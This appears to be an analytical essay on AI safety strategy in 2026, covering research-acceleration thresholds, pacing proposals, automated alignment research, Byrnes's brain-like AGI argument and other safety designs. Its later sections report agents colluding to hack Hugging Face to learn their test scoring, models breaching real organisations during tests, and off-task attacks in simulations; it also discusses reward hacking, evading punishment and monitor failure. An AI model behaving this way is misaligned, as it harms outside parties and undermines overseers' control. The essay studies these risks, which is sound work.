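Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026. If its models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, the six months between reports now cover what used to be a year of progress. METR's range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, which corresponds to roughly 8 to 18 months of progress at the earlier rate. To keep the same margin, the company would have to report more often or look further ahead.

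It is difficult to predict how much AI will speed up progress. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who has studied the question most closely, expected a speedup of only 15 to 30% this year. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by that forecast could easily have introduced them too late.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that the company meets if AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This can happen while people still direct the work. In its review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that watched only for a model able to do all its research alone could miss most of the speed-up.

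*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the previous day, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

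Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research. But a threshold for research speed doesn't fit well into a system that assesses models one at a time. The models that speed up the research may never reach the public, and a model's effect depends on how much computation the company gives it and how its staff use it. It makes more sense to assess the whole company, including its unreleased models.

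Anthropic was also right to count expected progress. Measuring research speed takes months of data, so a company that waited for clear evidence of a doubling would not act until well after it had crossed the threshold. But outsiders can't easily check a decision based on expectations about models they haven't seen.

### Outside evaluators and calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that industry and democratic governments manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

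Embedded evaluators can examine models long before release, which matters if the most capable ones stay inside the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started working with them. McCandlish explained in his ETV Bharat statement that their work is separate from METR's study, because that study began well before the commitment to embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

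METR's study had a similar limit, since Anthropic could redact what METR published. An evaluator who sees everything but can't publish it may still persuade the company to change course. If the company refuses, the public may never learn what the disagreement was about.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader control over the pace of frontier AI. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could also block a model's training or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable, so the rules would cover models that never go on sale.

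The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is adopting 14 days and may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A 14-day wait would hardly slow ordinary progress. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. In 14 days with the old model, staff would do work that takes 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by a little over two days. A 75-day wait would delay them by 12.5 days. The rule would have more effect in an emergency: if a new model made research five times as fast, a 14-day wait would delay the work by about 11 days.

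The rule also limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and Amodei's recommended period would allow four to six. But a company could avoid this limit by updating one model every few days, unless the rule counted updates as new models.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Before using major changes to its algorithms in training, the company will also assess whether they are safe and leave models easy to monitor. These assessments may matter more for prosaic alignment than the delay. For example, a change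 that let models reason in lists of numbers instead of words might make them cheaper to run and much harder to monitor.

Companies still have a strong reason not to slow down alone. In June Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which company was ahead. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but verifying this would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. An agreement would also need to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

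Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development. He thinks a halt would be infeasible, fears that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and believes that careful developers can make it safe. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief. The belief is crucial because a few extra months are valuable in the intermediate case from *Core Views*, where researchers can make AI safe with enough work. In the pessimistic case, a delay that ends on a fixed date only postpones the danger.

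### Automated alignment research

If AI doubles the pace of capability research, safety researchers need to speed up as well. In April 2026, Anthropic published an early test of whether AI could help them do so. Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

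Chen and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried a wider range of problems in August. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour.

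Each failure had three to five tests. The score on a test was

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so raising a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean across the tests. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. This prevented agents from succeeding on one test by neglecting another. Chen and colleagues also kept back a test that the agents never saw.

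For all ten failures, the top method improved results on the hidden test, and the methods selected for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The variety of tests was important because agents that concentrated on a single test did not find methods that carried over to others.

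The comparison with people is less impressive than the deception result suggests. Chen and colleagues collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. The agents' search was much cheaper, though, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150 for a researcher.

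The methods may also have reduced the models' general abilities. The study rejected any method that clearly did so, but its check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A company would need a more sensitive check before using these methods on a model that people rely on.

In the experiment most relevant to future systems, a weaker model trained a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples, it got the model to 65% on a broad safety audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This gives some support to Shah and colleagues' hope that each generation can help align the next, although the early version had already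 received some alignment training and the two models differed little in ability.

All of these successes, like those of automated capability research, depended on a score that a computer could calculate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards if a failure is new or too rare to have a test. For example, a model might behave well until it gained access to a company's finances. The agents could reduce deception on every existing test without making that failure less likely.

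Slow feedback is another obstacle. In 48 hours, five agents can run at most 480 half-hour trials. If a failure appeared only after three days of independent work, 480 trials would take the same five agents 288 days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is often quicker. They also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of cheating may not hold for an automated researcher that pursues a high score more strongly.

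One proposal is for people to choose or build the tests, agents to search for methods that pass them, and people to refine the best ones. This could free many researchers from routine experiments. Test designers would then have the harder job of finding previously unmeasured dangerous behaviour before the next model is ready.

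## Safety plans if general intelligence needs a new method or does not arrive

A new method would force developers to rethink safety plans, such as Google DeepMind's, that are built around current methods. How much the plans would have to change depends on the new method. If it only added lasting memory to a language model, most existing safety tools would still be usable. A machine that learned mainly from its own rewards, as AlphaZero did, would be a much bigger change, and people might have little time to prepare for it.

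### Byrnes's argument for a sudden rise in capability

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes a detailed case that the bigger change is coming. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never reach general intelligence and that "brain-like AGI" will. He means a machine that uses the same learning tricks as the human brain, though not necessarily with human goals. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence.) His argument is roughly this:

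1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses much the same learning procedure everywhere, and the plan for the whole brain fits in a small genome. The core of human intelligence must therefore be fairly simple.
2. That one design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these.
3. Language models don't use this procedure, and nobody has worked out what it is.
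4. Once somebody does, getting from an obscure research project to superintelligence will take little computation and little further work.

The safety implications come mostly from step 4. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a machine of human ability, using less than a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He estimates that the remaining research would take 0 to 30 person-years, and 15 people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, includes millions of person-years of research over the same range of ability.

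Byrnes expects so little work because of how the two kinds of system learn. A language model quickly gets close to human knowledge by imitating text, then has trouble going much further. A brain-like machine would have to learn from scratch. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, it would already have overcome the obstacles that might have stopped it, much as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. A research loop could speed this up, but he doesn't think it is necessary.

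If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a machine with general intelligence, so governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres. The developers might reach superintelligence before releasing anything. They also couldn't count on early versions to help with alignment, because inventing superintelligence would be easier for any version good enough to help. A careful group with a large lead and well-kept secrets might slow the process by months. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models will help the people trying to replace those models, who often present their work as safer.

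### Why a brain-like machine might be harder to align

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that today's models behave fairly well because they learned by imitation. People who write something kind are usually not planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates them is mostly kind too. Training on feedback then favours the better patterns the model already has.

He illustrates the importance of imitation with invented numbers. Before training, a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. That figure depends heavily on the starting point he chose, and the later steps matter more to a user because they raise the chance of a correct proof from 0.1% to 30%.

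A brain-like machine would learn about people without automatically copying them. In one of Byrnes's examples, an observer with no social instincts watches a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but has no wish to join the queue unless it already wants some. It could likewise learn what hurts people without caring whether they are hurt.

The machine's goals would come from its reward function, the code that scores how good an outcome is. Programs often find unintended ways to score well. One that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Punishing bad behaviour is also unreliable, because a machine can avoid punishment either by behaving well or by not getting caught, and Byrnes expects it to learn not to get caught. The machine would also keep learning after release, so its goals could change after it had passed every test.

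Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. The programmers will choose the reward function, and he thinks the part of the human brain's reward system that produces compassion could be written in only dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, so he studies the brain to find out.

His argument also applies to language models if reinforcement learning and continual learning make up more of their training. Developers could then lose much of the protection that imitation gave them, even in the continuation scenario.

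### Replies to Byrnes

A reply to the first post argues that a worse version of any new method will come before a good one. Researchers would probably combine the early version with language models and run it on large clusters. It could then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reply also points out that the core of a language model is simple enough to explain in 30 pages, yet developers needed many years to turn it into today's models. Ryan Greenblatt cites this reply in explaining his own view.

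The AlphaZero comparison is also weaker evidence for a sudden leap than Byrnes suggests. Programs took many years to go from beginner to champion level at chess and Go. The reply estimates that, even with a good learning method, going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond any human took 30 to 300 times as much computation. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough for human level, 300 cards would still cost little. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much computation the first useful version will need.

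Other comments on *Foom & Doom 1* question whether a new method is close. Neuroscientists have looked for the brain's learning procedure for decades. Several alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that the amount of computation matters more than the design. One reply is that the alternatives may all share a flaw. Another is that experiments using a human lifetime's worth of computation have only recently become affordable. One commenter puts the cost at about $200,000, falling to $30,000 within five years.

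In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates* said he had found a new version of Claude Code surprisingly capable and still friendly. That counts against the idea that greater ability always brings hostility. But it is weak evidence about a brain-like machine, because on Byrnes's account the friendliness comes from imitating people.

I​n my judgement the first step of Byrnes's argument is its weakest.

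A short genome limits the length of the brain's starting instructions, but it doesn't show that those instructions are easy to find or will run on one graphics card. The alignment argument is stronger because it assumes only a machine that learns mainly from reward and keeps learning. Such a machine could arrive slowly, on huge computers, and still be unlike anything current safety tests cover.

### Which safety tools would still work

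The table assumes a machine of that kind, whether or not it arrives suddenly.

| Tool | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and limits on access | Carry over | They restrict what any program can reach, however it learned |
| Outside evaluators and incident reports | Carry over | They depend on skilled people and legal access more than on a particular design |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Need rebuilding | The machine could fail a test today and learn the skill next week, so testers would also have to measure how fast it learns |
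| Interpretability | Needs rebuilding | Researchers could still record internal activity, but would have to find new patterns and keep checking their meaning as the weights change |
| Training on feedback | Needs rebuilding and may fail | Feedback would have to create good behaviour instead of selecting it from human examples |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Fails unless designers require it | The machine may not need words to think through a hard problem |
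| Spot checks by a weaker AI | Probably fail on long projects | The checker lacks what the stronger system has learned along the way |
| Tracking large training runs | Fails if training is cheap | A small group could train the machine without a large data centre |

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker AI that spot-checks one decision in a thousand can't judge the decision without knowing what the planner learned in those months, so it would have to repeat much of the project.

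Greenblatt is more optimistic. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that interpretability, control and training on feedback should transfer to other machine-learning methods. (Control means limiting the damage an AI could do even if it were misaligned.) He also expects developers to use language models as components of any new system. If they do, the system might still plan in words and start from human examples, and several tools in the table would need only repairs.

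Whether general intelligence needs a new method matters to anyone who has become more optimistic because of language models. In *How hard a problem is alignment*, the author thinks catastrophe is less likely than they did half a decade ago, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20% done. If a new method lacked those properties, some of that progress would no longer apply.

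### Work that depends less on the method

Some researchers study agents in general, without assuming how anyone will build them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, is a simple example. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value, U, to its owner. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that U is +10 and a 20% chance that it is −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows U will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general,

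E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over what the robot thinks possible. A robot that is uncertain about its owner's wishes, and cares about them, therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

This holds for any learning method, but it depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner chose wrongly more than a third of the time in this example, the robot would do better by acting. The robot also has no reason to wait once it is certain. And the result doesn't explain how to make a trained network care about its owner's wishes, which is the problem Byrnes is trying to solve. Engineers can use this kind of theory to decide what to aim for, but they would still need a method to build it.

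Security is more immediately useful because a laboratory that protects its model weights today can use the same staff and procedures for a new kind of model. If the new method made training cheap, the idea would need as much protection as the weights, because a rival could retrain the system from a short description. Researchers normally publish such ideas, and laboratories would have to decide which ones to keep secret before knowing which mattered.

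Institutions can also remain useful if the method changes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI, ways of tracking its progress, and forums for international coordination. They argue that these would stay valuable because they do not depend on one design. Evaluators would still have to learn about the new system, but a government that already employed good ones would start years ahead of one that had to hire them.

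Rules that apply only to large companies may not transfer so easily to a new method. Transformer reports that most start-ups looking beyond language models are working on world models or reinforcement learning, and that at least one won't say what it is doing. A law that covers only developers with enormous training runs would miss some of these start-ups.

### Designs with their own safety claims

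Two prominent proposals describe a different kind of AI that is meant to be safe by design, so they need a closer look than general work on agents.

#### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and later called the approach objective-driven AI. His system uses its world model to find the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

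The task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. The guardrail costs are penalties that the designers build in for predicted harm. For a kitchen robot, a fast route to the sink might have a low task cost, while swinging a knife near a person might have a very high guardrail cost. LeCun argues that his system is safer than a language model because it can't choose a plan without counting the guardrail costs, whereas a cleverly worded request can make a language model act against its training.

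That is an advantage if the cost functions are right and the predictions are accurate. But if the world model mistakes a child in a costume for a toy, it predicts no harm and the guardrail does nothing. A penalty for harm also has to define harm, and a system that searches hard for plans that minimize its cost functions will find any case the definition leaves out. Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves the alignment problem unsolved for similar reasons. LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. That would work for a kitchen robot, but it would be much less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

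#### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that explains the world without trying to change it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

The system would consider many theories instead of relying on the most likely one. To judge whether an action is dangerous, it would calculate

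P(harm) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being true and puts the risk of an action at 0.1%. A rival theory has a 10% chance and puts the risk at 30%. The average risk, weighted by those chances, is about 3.1%. If people set the limit at 1%, the system would block the action, but a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI in this way as a guardrail for other AI agents, as well as for research.

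It would avoid many of the problems that come with goals, since an accurate answer doesn't require the system to acquire money or avoid shutdown. But a predictor could become an agent if its training rewarded it for answers that made its own predictions come true. Users could also turn it into one by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and acting on the answers. Bengio and colleagues recognise both dangers.

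Companies may also prefer agents because agents do the work instead of only advising. That makes a guardrail the more promising use, since a company could add it to the agents it already sells. Neither LeCun nor Bengio has yet shown that his design works at the scale of a frontier model. Their proposals are worth testing now partly because, if one became the new method, developers could examine a safety argument for it before building the system.

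### Safety without general intelligence

A future without general intelligence would remove the worry about a machine that is better than people at everything. But people could still use capable AI to cause harm, and systems with limited abilities could still cause accidents.

Drexler's safety proposals suit this scenario well because he designed them for a world of separate AI services. His main idea is to give each service a bounded task and only the information and resources it needs. A translation program, for example, can know a great deal about the world without access to a bank account. People would guide and monitor the development of new services without approving every step.

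Drexler also wants systems to check one another. One program might propose a bridge design, a second look for weaknesses and a third estimate the cost. If three checkers each miss 10% of serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss 0.1%. If they are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same 10%. Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion between such systems fairly easily, because it is fragile and can be disrupted in many ways. Different training, separate information and no shared memory would all make it harder.

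Drexler doesn't claim that this makes AI safe in general. The risks he lists include addictive products, disruptive uses, and that AI services could help criminals or be used to build a dangerous general agent.

#### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar priorities with a different argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument depends more on the speed of adoption and people's ability to keep control than on any ingredient AI lacks.

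They think training models to refuse can't be the main defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Much of the defence should come from email filters, banks and software companies, which have more context. For accidents, they recommend ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a system no more access than it needs and making sure it fails safely.

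They also strongly emphasize resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose policies that rely on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because one leak or one cheap copy could defeat them. A hospital with good backups, for example, is safer whether an attack comes from a leaked model, a foreign government or a teenager.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 make the scenario without general intelligence look less safe. On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Roughly, this means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group access to the model's full abilities and made the public version refuse advanced requests. The rating does not depend on general intelligence, so a model could reach it without lasting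 memory or any skill in the physical world.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. It reported a fourth incident in September.

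The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the view that collusion is easy to prevent. It doesn't refute Drexler, because the agents had similar training and found a way to communicate, and he had recommended against both conditions. But the laboratory had believed the agents were separate, and his proposal requires developers to enforce that separation against systems that are good at finding gaps in it.

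Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly argue that tighter access and better monitoring might have prevented much of this. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, which is a good argument for strong defences at the target. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents caused harm during testing, before any business had to reorganise to use them.

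These incidents also fit a warning from Byrnes, who wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was making models more willing to cheat. An agent that breaks into a company to learn about its score is pursuing a narrow goal much too far. The incidents show that an AI can act against its developer's wishes, and harm people outside the laboratory, without general intelligence or a new method, though they don't show a lasting plan to take power.

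The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar in simulations. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better models were not more restrained in this test. A laboratory that expects only the non-general scenario therefore still needs strict limits on its agents, both during development and after release.

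### Dividing effort before the answer is known

A laboratory has to divide its safety work between the three scenarios without knowing which will happen. Suppose it has one programme for each, and each programme helps in only one scenario. Suppose too that every doubling of effort in a programme adds the same benefit, so that early work is worth more than later work. The laboratory then wants to maximise

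p₁s₁ log x₁ + p₂s₂ log x₂ + p₃s₃ log x₃

where p is the probability of a scenario, x is the share of effort that goes to its programme, and s is the stakes, meaning how much good that work could do if the scenario happened. Moving a little effort into a programme adds ps/x. At the best division this is equal for all three, since otherwise the laboratory could gain by moving effort from one to another. Each share must therefore be proportional to probability times stakes.

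In an invented example, the laboratory assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the continuation scenario, 0.3 to the new-method scenario and 0.1 to the non-general scenario. If the stakes are equal, it divides its effort 60%, 30% and 10%. If work on the new-method scenario could do twice as much good, perhaps because fewer people have tried it, that scenario's weight doubles to 0.6. The weights then total 1.3 and the shares become about 46%, 46% and 8%, so the new-method scenario deserves as much effort as continuation even though the laboratory thinks it half as likely.

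Stakes in this sense are different from danger. Even if the new-method scenario were terrible, its stakes would be low if nobody could do anything useful until the method existed. The formula also gives every programme some effort, because the logarithm makes having no programme infinitely bad, but this mathematical feature is a poor reason to fund a useless project.

#### When the same work helps in several scenarios

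The assumption that programmes don't overlap is the least realistic one. Security, skilled evaluators and incident reporting help in all three scenarios. Suppose an hour of this shared work is worth half an hour of specialised work in every scenario. With the original probabilities and equal stakes, the best plan puts 80% of effort into shared work and 20% into the continuation programme.

| Scenario | Useful effort with three separate programmes | Useful effort with 80% shared work |
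|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 60% | 20% + half of 80% = 60% |
| New-method | 30% | Half of 80% = 40% |
| Non-general | 10% | Half of 80% = 40% |

The plan with shared work does as well as the plan without it in the continuation scenario and better in the other two, so the laboratory should prefer it however likely each scenario is. In this model, shared work is worth funding once it is more than a third as useful as specialised work in each of the three scenarios.

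Safety work that applies to several scenarios will not be equally useful in all of them, and its returns diminish. After a laboratory has fixed the worst gaps in its security, another hundred engineers may add less than ten people studying reward functions. There is still reason to look for work that helps in several scenarios before arguing about whether the new-method scenario has a 20% or a 40% chance. Some of this work sounds specialised. Research on AI that keeps learning, for instance, would help with both a brain-like machine and a language model that had lasting memory.

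### Which work can wait

A project can wait for a warning only if the warning leaves enough time to finish it. If Byrnes is right that anyone will get at most two years' warning, a five-year research programme has to begin at least three years before the new method looks important. He expected the method to arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025, so there may be time for slow research, but nobody will know when it is about to run out.

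Work that needs details of the new system, such as mapping its network's internal patterns, can wait because nobody can do it properly until the system exists. Meanwhile, researchers can practise on small systems that learn from reward and keep changing, to find out which of their tools stop working.

Sarma and colleagues suggest timing each response to suit the kind of harm. Security measures should be in place before a system is sold, based on what it can do in tests. Governments can base help for displaced workers on measurable job losses and wages, but they need years to set up the programmes to deliver it. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans based on slow progress if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research.

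Those signs would help a laboratory prepare for the continuation scenario, but they could miss a new method that still performed worse than language models on every test. Sarma and colleagues warn that preparing too early does harm that is easy to overlook because it is spread out. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and keep useful defensive tools from people who need them. These harms are a better argument against strict rules for an unknown technology than against paying a few dozen people to study it.

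The large computers that laboratories already own could shorten the warning further. Scott Alexander's point in Astral Codex Ten about scaling up a new method quickly also applies to dangerous methods. Laboratories could agree in advance that an unfamiliar method must pass a safety review before each large increase in its computing budget. The review would require few resources while the method ran at a small scale, and it would let safety researchers study the system before its developers knew how capable it would become.
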